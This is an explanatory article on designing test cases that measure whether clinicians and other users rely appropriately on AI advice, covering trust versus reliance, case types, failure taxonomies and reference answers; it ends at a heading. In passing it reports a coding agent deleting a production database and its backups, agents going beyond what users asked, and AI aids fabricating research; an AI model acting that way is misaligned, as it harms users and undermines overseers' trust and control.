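# Designing test cases to find out whether people rely on AI advice appropriately

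## What the tests measure and why they need several types of case

A decision aid is a system that gives advice on a decision that a person makes. To find out whether people use such advice well, researchers show them prepared cases. The researchers know the right answer to each case, control what the aid advises, and record what the person does. Here is an invented case of the kind a clinician might see:

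> A 58-year-old woman has felt burning on urination for two days. She has no fever, no back pain and no allergies, and her kidneys work normally. She takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat. The AI system diagnoses a simple bladder infection and recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for three days. The clinician must accept or reject the recommendation.

The diagnosis is right, and doctors often prescribe that antibiotic for it. But the woman takes warfarin, and the antibiotic strengthens its effect and can cause serious bleeding, so a clinician who checks the prescription against her medicines should reject it. If she didn't take warfarin, the advice would be fine.

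Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, used cases built on this pattern. They recruited 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, and gave each person 21 short patient descriptions with AI recommendations. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. (A 45-second limit in one version left 50 decisions blank, which the researchers counted as rejections. Without those, the figures are 52% and 13%.)

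### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is whether the person follows, changes or rejects the AI's advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when a clinician accepts the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as when a clinician rejects the same antibiotic for an otherwise identical patient who does not take warfarin.

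*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that researchers still build on, places trust partway between beliefs and action. Beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes what the person intends to do, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people act on their intentions.

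If that picture is right, trust ratings should correlate only weakly with behaviour, and in experiments they do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people online to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI system's predictions. Participants' trust scores correlated with how often they agreed with the system at r = 0.25, which means the two measures share about 6% of their variation (0.25 squared). People who rated their knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust in the system but relied on it as much as everyone else.

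A single case shows the same gap between trust and acceptance among the nurses and physicians. In one of the two series that Choudhury and colleagues used, the first wrong recommendation came at case five. Mean trust dropped from 5.38 to 3.56 on a seven-point scale, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation. Across both series, participants rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than their trust in right advice. Anyone who saw only the ratings would conclude that these clinicians could tell good advice from bad, and would miss how much bad advice they accepted. However, each wrong recommendation was tied to a particular patient and position in the series, which may explain some of the drop in trust. The averages also do not show whether the people who doubted a recommendation were the ones who accepted it.

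Few medical studies collect enough data to examine how clinicians rely on AI advice. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only five that measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. When researchers don't measure decisions, it is hard to say why an AI aid did or didn't help.

Counting how often people follow the aid is not enough either. If an aid is right 95 times in 100 and a clinician accepts everything it recommends, her decisions will be very accurate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, argue that this is mere compliance. The definition of appropriate reliance they adopt requires the ability to tell right advice from wrong and the willingness to act on the difference. Accepting everything from such an aid may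 be a sensible policy when checking is slow and mistakes do little harm, but it does not help the woman on warfarin. An experiment should be able to distinguish a clinician who has that policy from one who would have caught the error.

### Older ideas from the study of automation

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks and the alarm sounds wrongly in 5% of the others, operators hear about 50 false alarms for every real one and may understandably begin to ignore the alarm.

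Lee and See give an example of each. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the other, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the machines could have brought.

Lee and See also worked out what it would mean for trust to fit a system's abilities. They describe three properties:

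- **Calibration** is the match between how much a person trusts the system and what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust separates different levels of ability. Someone who gives a trust score of 70 out of 100 to an aid that is right 60% of the time, and 75 to an aid that is right 95% of the time, has poor resolution.
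- **Specificity** has two forms. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each part of a system according to what that part can do, for instance relying on an aid's diagnoses while checking its doses. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the system's ability changes from one moment or situation to the next.

These properties affect which cases a test needs. If the aid performs equally well throughout, researchers can check calibration only at that level of ability and cannot measure resolution. They need cases that cover more than one function to observe functional specificity, and the aid must get better or worse during the test for them to observe temporal specificity.

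Aids also fail in different ways, and Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, defines two kinds of human error that can follow. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The warfarin case tests for a commission error. To test for an omission error on the same facts, researchers could let the clinician pick the antibiotic herself and have the aid's drug-interaction check show no warning.

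In the first of Skitka's studies, 80 students performed tasks on a simplified flight simulator, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of those instructions on average, 23.1% followed all six, and only one student followed none.

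On average, these students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. People who underestimated the aid still followed most of its wrong instructions, which is one more reason not to infer people's behaviour from their opinions.

Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because the aid was right in most of them. A writer for Aviation Today (2000) still thought the results should worry anyone who designs cockpits. The aid can look helpful or dangerous depending on which events one counts.

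### Answering before or after seeing the advice

Experimenters also have to decide when the participant sees the advice. They usually treat the participant as a judge and the AI as an adviser, a setup psychologists developed to study advice between people. The adviser gives an opinion, and the judge alone makes the final decision. In the classic version, the judge estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees the adviser's estimate and may revise the first answer.

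In an answer-first design, participants answer alone, see the advice, then answer again. In an advice-first design, they see the advice together with the case and answer once, as the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study did.

Suppose a clinician decides to give the woman on warfarin the antibiotic that the aid recommended. In an advice-first design, researchers can't tell whether the aid persuaded the clinician or whether she would have chosen that drug anyway. In an answer-first design, they may find that the clinician first wrote down a safe alternative and then abandoned it, so the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants accepted 73% of the aid's suggestions overall. But when participants in the answer-first group had begun with a different answer from the aid's, they switched to its answer only 35% of the time. Much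 of the apparent reliance in the 73% figure is people and the aid happening to agree.

The drawback is that asking for an answer first may change how people treat the advice, and studies disagree about how. Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance, but Spillner and colleagues compared the two designs and found more over-reliance in the answer-first group. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a decision were more open to the aid's suggestion. However, their participants had nothing real at stake, and busy professionals may behave differently.

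In a trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult an AI system either from the start of a case or after writing down their own assessment. Physicians who saw the AI output first scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for the patient.

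The researchers could compare physicians' answers before and after the AI's advice only in the answer-first group. The initial answers, written with ordinary reference sources, averaged 75% and served as the baseline for physicians without AI. After the advice, the score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Physicians pasted their own answers into the live AI system along with the case, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that its supposedly independent analysis drew on those answers. Researchers can prevent this by writing the advice in advance.

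Most researchers accept the drawback. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used an answer-first design and four used an advice-first design; some used both. The answer-first design is reasonable for learning how advice changes minds, but Spillner and colleagues recommend testing in the order in which people will use the aid if the goal is to predict what will happen in a particular workplace.

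### Why one type of case is not enough

A case type is a class of cases defined by how the advice relates to the right answer and to other opinions. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a conclusion about reliance can depend on which types the researchers include. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed for nine patients each, working from a list of medicines for every patient. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios, the prescribing software warned only of the dangerous medicine. In another third, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. In the rest, it gave no warnings, and the students knew it was not checking.

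| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Student left out the safe comparison medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |
| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Compared with no alerts, correct alerts cut the total number of errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised it by 86.6%. Errors rose even though the students had a drug reference inside the software and had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. Lyell and colleagues needed to test both types of alert, because results from correct alerts alone would have led them to recommend the system and results from incorrect alerts alone would have led them to reject it.

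The choice of cases matters just as much for telling users apart. Take a set of 12 cases. In six the advice is correct. In three it contains an obvious error, such as a migraine tablet for a bladder infection. In the last three it contains a subtle error, meaning wrong advice that reads as plausible and that a person can catch only by checking it against particular facts, as with the warfarin. Four imaginary users work through the set:

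| User | Correct advice accepted (of 6) | Obvious errors rejected (of 3) | Subtle errors rejected (of 3) | Appropriate responses (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Catches only obvious errors | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Tells right from wrong throughout | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

When a test includes all three case types, every user has a different pattern of results. If the cases with correct advice are removed, the user who rejects everything scores six out of six, the same as the user who tells right from wrong. Researchers who test only with errors will therefore mistake blanket suspicion for good judgement. If they use such a test to choose a training course, they may pick the one that teaches people to ignore the aid.

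Without the obvious errors, a user who accepts everything would get the same score as one who catches only obvious errors, six out of nine. Obvious errors reveal who is not paying attention, since any attentive person will catch them. This matters because someone who accepts a subtle error may have checked the advice and missed the problem, or may never have checked at all, and those two people need different help.

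Without the subtle errors, the user who catches only obvious ones scores nine out of nine, the same as the best user in the table. This is probably the most dangerous confusion of the three, because a hospital could take the perfect score as evidence that its staff will catch the aid's mistakes. If the researchers drop both kinds of error, three of the four users get full marks and only the one who rejects everything scores lower.

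Including every type of case does not help if researchers report only a single total. A user who accepts all the advice and a user who rejects all of it both score six out of 12, and someone who tossed a coin for each case would also average six. The differences appear in the separate columns, which is why the formulas for scoring reliance treat right and wrong advice separately.

Group averages can hide the same differences. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations. On the 12 cases above, a group would produce that figure if everyone caught only the obvious errors, or if half the people accepted everything and the other half made no mistakes. The first group needs practice in checking details, while in the second the problem is limited to the people who accept everything. To tell the two groups apart, researchers have to sort the wrong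 advice by how hard it is to catch and then look at each person's pattern of answers.

Even the full set of 12 cases would miss a fifth user who judges advice well when working alone but gives up correct advice as soon as a senior colleague disagrees with it. She would score 12 out of 12 because no colleague appears in any of the cases. Identifying her requires another type of case, expert conflict, in which the advice contradicts a qualified person's judgement.

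## Choosing which failures to test

A designer who wants to include a subtle error still has to choose which one. An aid could recommend the wrong antibiotic for the woman on warfarin, get the dose wrong, cite an outdated guideline, or recommend home treatment for an infection that needs hospital care. No clinician will sit through a test of every possible mistake, so researchers can start from a taxonomy of failure modes, a sorted list of the recurring ways AI systems go wrong, to decide which to test.

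A designer can write several types of case from one failure mode. If an aid overlooks drug interactions, for example, the designer can write a case with a subtle error (the warfarin case), one with an obvious error (the same advice under a red banner reading "patient takes warfarin, do not combine") and one with correct advice (the same infection in a woman who takes no other medicines).

The designer therefore starts with the failure mode and works out what the user would see on the screen. The designer then writes easier and harder versions of the error, adds the matching case in which the advice is right, and cuts the list of cases to a length people can finish. Working out what the user would see is the hard part, and how hard it is depends on what the taxonomy classifies.

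### What the taxonomies classify

The easiest taxonomies to use sort errors by content, meaning what is wrong with the advice itself. Ozkan (2026), in *MedFailBench*, sorts unsafe answers from medical AI systems into six categories:

- missed urgent escalation, where the patient needs urgent assessment and the answer leaves that out
- unsafe remote dosing, where the answer implies a change of medicine although facts needed for the decision are missing
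- unsafe discharge reassurance, where the answer reassures a patient who still has unexplained warning signs
- evidence fabrication or overclaiming
- unsafe protocol execution, where the answer turns general guidance into steps to carry out
- source support gaps, where someone needs to check whether the source supports the answer

Each category describes something a user could read on a screen, so a designer can turn it into a test case almost directly. The warfarin case doesn't fit neatly into any of the six. Unsafe remote dosing comes closest, but it covers advice given without the necessary facts. In the warfarin case, the crucial fact is in the record and the aid doesn't use it.

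Ozkan, a hospital doctor in Istanbul, wrote 44 synthetic cases and rated each for severity from 1 (awkward wording) to 5 (unsafe action, false reassurance or delaying emergency care). More than half got a 5 and none got a 1 or 2. Ozkan reviewed all the cases alone, so we don't know how often a second clinician would choose the same labels. The labels also don't show which errors people catch, because no users took part.

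Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classify breakdowns between a person and an AI agent (a system that takes actions for its user). They read 695 reported incidents and found 12 failure modes in three stages. While the agent works, users may not know that they are dealing with an AI, where its information comes from or what it is doing. They may be unable to constrain it, or it may go beyond what they asked. After something goes wrong, people may not notice, may notice too late, may fail to regain control, or may be unable to repair the damage. Over time, the agent's behaviour may drift, its permissions may gradually expand, and people may come to depend on it.

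Much of this list has no counterpart in a test of advice. One coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, but a decision aid can't do that because the person carries out the decision. Unclear provenance and undetected errors do apply to advice. An aid can cite a study that does not exist, for example. For undetected errors, Wang and colleagues give the example of an A$440,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte, in which people found fabricated research only after publication. A designer can put an error into a case but can't specify that nobody notices it, because the test is supposed to find out whether anyone does.

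Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, work from the human side. They divide collaboration into four stages (task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption) and describe six clusters of risk:

- trust miscalibration
- cognitive burden
- accountability gaps
- capability erosion
- goal misalignment
- anxiety and stress about AI

Trust miscalibration includes both over-reliance and under-reliance, so it belongs in the scoring. To study cognitive burden and accountability gaps, a designer can vary conditions such as how many warnings participants must read or who signs off on the decision. Capability erosion takes months or years, so a one-hour session can't show it. Ahmed and colleagues drew the scheme from existing literature and acknowledge that the links they propose between the risks still need testing. The scheme is a useful checklist of conditions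 and outcomes, but it offers designers little help in deciding what the wrong advice should be.

### From 12 failure modes to 24 scenarios

The remaining approach is to classify failures by cause. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, started from an earlier taxonomy that traces failures of generative AI to its design, its development and evaluation, its release or its use. They dropped two of its failure modes. One was the resources that AI consumes, which rarely shows up in a single conversation, and the other was weakness against adversarial prompts, which overlapped with other modes. That left 12:

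- hallucination
- failure of commonsense reasoning
- failure of safety guardrails
- failure to comply with contextual norms
- problematic data collection and use
- data quality issues
- lack of transparency about what the model can do
- undisclosed or unwelcome use
- malicious use
- improper use
- unanticipated use
- contested use

The researchers wrote two short scenarios for each mode, 24 in all. Each scenario describes what the person is doing (the use case) and a failure. More than half fictionalise incidents from two public repositories, and others came from anecdotes people told the team. The researchers invented a chatbot called Waso so that opinions about ChatGPT wouldn't affect the answers. In one scenario, a user asks Waso about a dog with diarrhoea, and Waso recommends euthanasia and lists clinics that will do it. In another, a user wants recipes for a friend with a nut allergy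 and gets one that contains a cereal with nuts.

Eight experts in responsible AI who had not helped write the scenarios then checked them. Each expert saw 12, and four experts judged each scenario. They first picked the failure modes they thought best explained what happened, with the definitions in front of them. Then they read the team's explanation, rated how much they agreed with it, and compared it with their first choice.

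The team counted a scenario as validated if at least three of its four experts agreed with the explanation, and 21 of the 24 passed. The researchers discussed the other three. They moved two to a different failure mode because at least three experts had picked that mode at the start. For example, they moved a scenario in which Waso reproduces long passages from a paywalled article to problematic data collection. They settled the third, a trivia question in which Waso claims that no African country begins with K, by reading the experts' comments. They also added a second plausible failure mode to four of the validated scenarios, again because at least three experts had chosen it.

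So for seven of the 24 scenarios, the experts either disputed the intended cause or saw another that fitted as well. The pass mark was also fairly lenient, because it is easier to agree with an explanation one has just read than to arrive at it alone. Still, a designer of reliance tests could copy most of the procedure: real incidents, two scenarios per failure, outside experts who give their own answer before they see the intended one, and a stated pass mark. The experts would also have to judge how hard each error is to notice and what the user should do about it. Li and colleagues didn't need those judgements, but a reliance test depends on both.

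The researchers gave the scenarios to 960 people in the United States, one scenario each. Half read only the use case and described what could go wrong. Hallucination came up in 26.7% of their answers and poor-quality output in 27.8%, while few people mentioned malicious use or problematic data collection. The other half also read about the failure and judged how likely it was.

All of this measures awareness of risk rather than reliance, because no participant received advice to follow or reject. Someone who can explain what a hallucination is may still accept a dose that an AI hallucinated, just as Skitka's students followed an aid they knew could be wrong.

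### When the cause does not show

The experts' disagreements point to a weakness in any taxonomy based on causes. Suppose the aid recommends the antibiotic for the woman on warfarin. The model may never have learned about the interaction, the hospital's software may have failed to pass on her list of medicines, or the developer may have trained the model on outdated guidance. In each case, the clinician reads the same recommendation and should reject it.

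Failures can also arise in how a system reaches its answer. For example, a medical aid may consist of several AI agents that discuss a patient and then give a joint answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) audited 14,400 cases from such systems. In about 5% of cases, a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view. In about 5%, with some overlap, the system ignored contradictions in the agents' reasoning. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether an agent objected and was overruled.

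If a designer writes one case for each of these four causes, all four cases test the same thing, but the designer may report that the set covers four failure modes.

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty with real patients in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They had an AI system review the medication records of 277 people in north-west England, and an experienced clinician graded the results. They found 178 failures and recorded the reason for each (why the system failed) separately from its mode (how the failure showed). In 54 of the failures, the system acted before it had the information it needed. They attributed 42 of these to overconfidence and 12 to "process blindness", which means pursuing the right goal by unsafe steps. If the system recommends starting apixaban, a blood thinner, for a patient whose bleeding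 risk nobody has worked out, the doctor can't tell which of the two reasons applies and doesn't need to know.

A workable rule is to merge two categories when the user would see the same screen and should respond the same way. Wang and colleagues took a similar approach, defining their failure modes by observable evidence rather than guesses about intentions. Two of them then independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across modes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

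The rule does not hold when the cause of an error is visible in the advice, for instance when the aid lists the medicines it used and warfarin is not among them. Such an error deserves its own test case, because an attentive clinician could catch it from the advice alone.

Errors with the same cause can also cluster in certain kinds of case. An aid that cannot read hospital discharge letters will go wrong mostly with patients who have just left hospital, and a clinician who knows this can check those patients more carefully. Doing so is an example of what Lee and See call functional specificity. To find out whether people use such knowledge, researchers have to tell participants about the limitation and include several cases that it affects and several that it doesn't. Otherwise, the cause matters only to the engineers who will repair the aid.

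### What experimenters have already tried

Before writing new test cases, a designer can look for existing ones in an online library of trust experiments hosted by King's College London. The library grew out of a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems (TAS). *A Practical Taxonomy of TAS-related Usecase Scenarios* (Masters, Young and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers usually invent a new scenario for each study, and that some of these turn out badly. The team wanted to collect scenarios that others could reuse in different fields and with different measurements. But the 18 likely users who attended their workshop mostly wanted details of particular studies and their results. The team compromised by keeping reusability at the centre of the taxonomy and letting visitors search by field and leave comments.

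The TAS Library's *How it Works* page lists the features by which the library classifies an experiment. Three of them matter most here:

- Risk may be financial, physical, environmental, psychological, a threat to privacy, or simply failure at the task. It may also be speculative, when participants only imagine a future risk.
- The test environment is either "in the wild", such as a shopping centre, or one of several kinds of laboratory, including online studies.
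- Measurement may be behavioural, physiological, self-reported or external, as when a regulator makes the assessment.

Other features cover the type of trust, the stage of the relationship, the kinds of interaction and system, and whether the experiment needs special skills or equipment. Some entries also have a pattern, such as the one the TAS Library's *Explanation of Terms* calls reliability calibration. In this pattern, a system makes a series of recommendations while the experimenters vary its reliability, for example by having it give incorrect advice.

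Two entries show how varied the studies with that pattern are. In Lu's *Clinical decision support* entry, medical professionals confirm or reject prescriptions after receiving AI recommendations, some correct and some incorrect. The risk is physical, and the measurement is self-reported. In Lu's *Classifier + EEG* entry, people wear a cap that records brain activity while they watch four dials for automation failures. The risk is task failure, and the measurement is both physiological and self-reported.

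The library has no feature for the kind of error in the advice, so a designer can use it to find experiments with wrong prescriptions but not to tell whether those prescriptions were absurd or plausible. Filtering for behavioural measurement will also miss the prescription experiment, which the library classifies as self-reported even though its participants accept or reject every prescription.

*The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, a proposal for clinical simulation training, comes closer to naming case types. It describes three ways trust can go wrong: clinicians may accept advice without enough scrutiny, reject useful advice, or seek and follow AI input that adds nothing. Testing the first requires cases with wrong advice, and testing the second requires cases with correct advice. The third could be tested with questions the clinician can answer at a glance,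 where consulting the AI only wastes time. None of the three involves a disagreement with a colleague.

According to *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision aids, researchers rarely analyse over-trust and under-trust together. They focus on raising trust when clinicians reject an aid and patients do worse, and on the algorithm's accuracy when clinicians accept its errors.

The correctness of the advice is one of the four factors that researchers most often study in AI-assisted medical decisions, according to the scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant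 errors. The physicians who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse, even though everyone had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* showed doctors chest X-rays with correct or incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. This is close to expert conflict, but each piece of advice had only one label. To study a conflict, researchers would have to show doctors an AI opinion and a radiologist's opinion that disagree.

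### A coverage table for one aid

A designer can cross the failures with the case types in a table to see which combinations the test will cover. For example, an aid might review a patient's medicines and recommend changes, which a family doctor or pharmacist accepts or rejects. Normand and colleagues tested a system of this kind, and their counts give a rough idea of how often each failure occurs. The rows below regroup their 178 failures by what the clinician would see, so the 54 cases of acting too early share one row.

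| Failure (share of 178) | Correct advice | Obvious error | Subtle error | Expert conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before gathering information (30%) | Start apixaban; the record contains a full bleeding-risk assessment | Start apixaban; the advice itself notes "bleeding risk not assessed" | Start apixaban; nobody has assessed bleeding risk and the advice doesn't mention it | Start apixaban after a full assessment; a colleague would wait |
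| Applies a guideline that doesn't suit the patient (28%) | Restart heart medicines that a fit 60-year-old ran out of | Restart them for a patient in the last days of life | Restart them for a frail 80-year-old who stopped nine months ago | Leave them off for the frail patient; a cardiologist wants them back |
| Misreads how UK doctors prescribe (17%) | Remove a tablet left on the list after a dose change | Remove one of two ramipril tablets marked "total dose 3.75 mg" | Remove one of two ramipril tablets that together make up the intended dose | Keep both tablets; a pharmacist thinks one is a duplicate |
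| Gets a fact wrong (14%) | Stop a drug because kidney function is below the official limit | Treat the heart drug Monomil XL as an opioid | Stop a drug because of a limit that is slightly wrong | Apply the official limit; a colleague remembers an older one |
| Right goal, unsafe steps (6%) | Reduce amitriptyline gradually | Stop long-term steroid tablets today | Stop amitriptyline today | Reduce it gradually; a colleague would stop at once |
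| Misses a problem (5%) | Report no problems; there are none | Report no problems; the patient has a severe penicillin allergy and a penicillin prescription | Report no problems; the patient takes methotrexate without folic acid | Report no problems, correctly; a pharmacist suspects one |

The subtle errors and the mistake about Monomil XL are based on failures that Normand and colleagues recorded. The other cells are invented. The aid is always right in the last column, so a finished set of test cases would also need conflicts in which the colleague is right.

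Even one case per cell makes 24 cases, slightly more than the 21 that Choudhury and colleagues gave their clinicians, so the designer has to rank the cells. Engineers do this with failure mode and effects analysis, in which they score each possible fault for likelihood, harm and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. The next table applies the method to the subtle errors, with scores from 1 to 3. Likelihood gets a 3 if the row accounts for at least a quarter of the failures and a 1 if it accounts for less than a tenth. Detection gets a 1 if the error is evident from the advice itself, a 2 if the contradicting fact is in the record, and a 3 if the clinician has to notice that something is missing or rely on outside knowledge. The harm scores are illustrative, and in a real project clinicians would set them.

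| Subtle error | Likelihood | Harm | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban without a bleeding-risk assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Heart medicines for the frail patient | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Slightly wrong kidney limit | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Methotrexate without folic acid | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Ramipril tablet removed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Amitriptyline stopped at once | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

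The apixaban case ranks first even if the clinicians lower its harm score to 2. The ranking of the other cases is less certain, mainly because the likelihood scores come from one system, built on a model released in August 2025, and one clinician, who saw the system's output while grading it. Normand and colleagues suspect that seeing the output made the clinician too ready to agree with it.

That would affect missed problems most, since a reviewer who starts from the aid's list can easily overlook what it lacks. The category also looks too small. It contains nine failures, yet in 28 patients everything the system flagged was right and the clinician still found something it had missed. Without the likelihood scores, the methotrexate case ties for second place. It probably belongs in the set, especially as Lyell and colleagues' students so often prescribed a dangerous medicine that the software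 had failed to flag.

Incident reports don't show how likely each failure is either. Wang and colleagues counted 224 incidents of unclear provenance and 38 in which users couldn't see what the agent was doing, but they warn that these counts reflect what people reported, not how often each failure happens. For example, a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrects without reporting it never reaches a public database. The best way to estimate likelihoods is to run the aid on a sample of the patients it will serve.

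Designers also need to choose deliberately how harmful the tested failures are. The clinician in Normand and colleagues' study judged that following the advice would do no harm in 48.3% of the failures and only mild harm in 43.5%. In Ozkan's collection, 37 of the 44 cases score 4 or 5 for severity. A designer who samples real failures will therefore get mostly errors that do little or no harm, while borrowing from Ozkan will produce mostly dangerous ones. Clinicians may reasonably let a harmless error pass, so a high acceptance rate means something different in each set.

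Whether people detect an error depends on their background and on the length of the patient's record. A British pharmacist will probably see at once that two strengths of ramipril add up to the intended dose, while a doctor trained elsewhere may not. Normand and colleagues' system scored 0.83 out of 1 for patients on four medicines or fewer and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, so it did worst when the clinician had the most to read. A test that uses only short, tidy records will make the errors look easier to catch than they are.

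Multiplying the scores only makes sense for subtle errors. Obvious errors always score low on detection, but the set still needs one or two of them. Correct advice contains no error to detect, so the simplest choice is the partner of each subtle error selected. For expert conflict, the designer should prefer rows where colleagues really disagree, such as those on heart medicines for frail patients.

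A first set might then contain the top four subtle errors, the four correct cases paired with them, two obvious errors and two conflicts. That leaves out the ramipril and amitriptyline rows, which together account for nearly a quarter of the failures that Normand and colleagues found. The researchers should report both rows as untested.

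## Fixing the right answer and writing cases with correct advice

To count over-reliance and under-reliance, researchers compare people's decisions to the reference answer, the answer the study counts as right for a case. If the reference answer is wrong, the study misclassifies people's reliance. Suppose the researchers think the aid is right to recommend apixaban, but a newer guideline advises against it for this patient. They will record under-reliance for a clinician who knows the guideline and rejects the advice, and appropriate reliance for one who accepts whatever the aid recommends.

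Researchers therefore need to settle the answer before they write any advice. They choose a source for the case, ask several experts to answer it independently, use a rule to resolve disagreements, and check the result against current guidelines.

### Where the cases come from

The most realistic cases come from real patient records, which contain conflicting signs that a writer might not think to invent. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) took six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a hospital database and wrote up each one with examination and imaging findings from the discharge notes.

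Cases based on real patient records take more effort to prepare and give the designer less control. *Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records*, a trial of teaching cases, lists the burdens of following privacy rules, removing identifying details and standardising the text. The designer also has to find a patient who fits the failure to be tested. Even then, the patient's outcome doesn't establish the right answer, because a patient can survive a bad decision or die after a good one. Sivaraman and colleagues note that it is hard to trace an outcome to one decision in a long stay in intensive care.

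Published cases and exam questions come with an answer, but participants may have seen them before, and the AI model may have been trained on them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, wanted dermatology case reports that could not have been in their models' training data. Publication year was an unreliable guide, because 96 of 1,372 reports had been public earlier, for instance as preprints. They then used a language model to turn the reports into 1,538 draft questions, and removed 457 because the text gave away the answer. Journals also choose case reports for their teaching value, so few describe ordinary patients.

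Drafting text with a language model gives the designer the most control for the least money. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of such drafts. Experts often found the drafts plausible, but also found wrong treatments, missing details, questions with more than one right answer and clues that gave the answer away. Many questions were too easy. In one of the studies, students' satisfaction did not match experts' judgements of accuracy and safety, so a convincing case is not evidence that its medical content is correct.

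For a breast imaging simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to write 15 cases: five benign, five intermediate and five malignant. Two radiologists, one with 23 years' experience and one with four, specified the cases, then reviewed and edited them together and agreed on the reference answers. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw every case once, in one of its two versions.

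Early-stage trainees chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a fitting estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. Advanced trainees did so in 90.7% and 89.3%. Because both versions of a case described the same patient, differences between patients can't explain the early-stage trainees' drop.

The reference answers are weaker than the design. The patients were invented, so no biopsy or follow-up could confirm the diagnoses, and "right" means only that two radiologists agreed. These radiologists had also chosen each diagnosis before the text existed and reviewed the text together, so nobody knows how often an independent radiologist would have answered differently. Advanced trainees scored about 90%, which suggests that most answers were at least clear to trained readers.

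### Getting experts to agree on an answer

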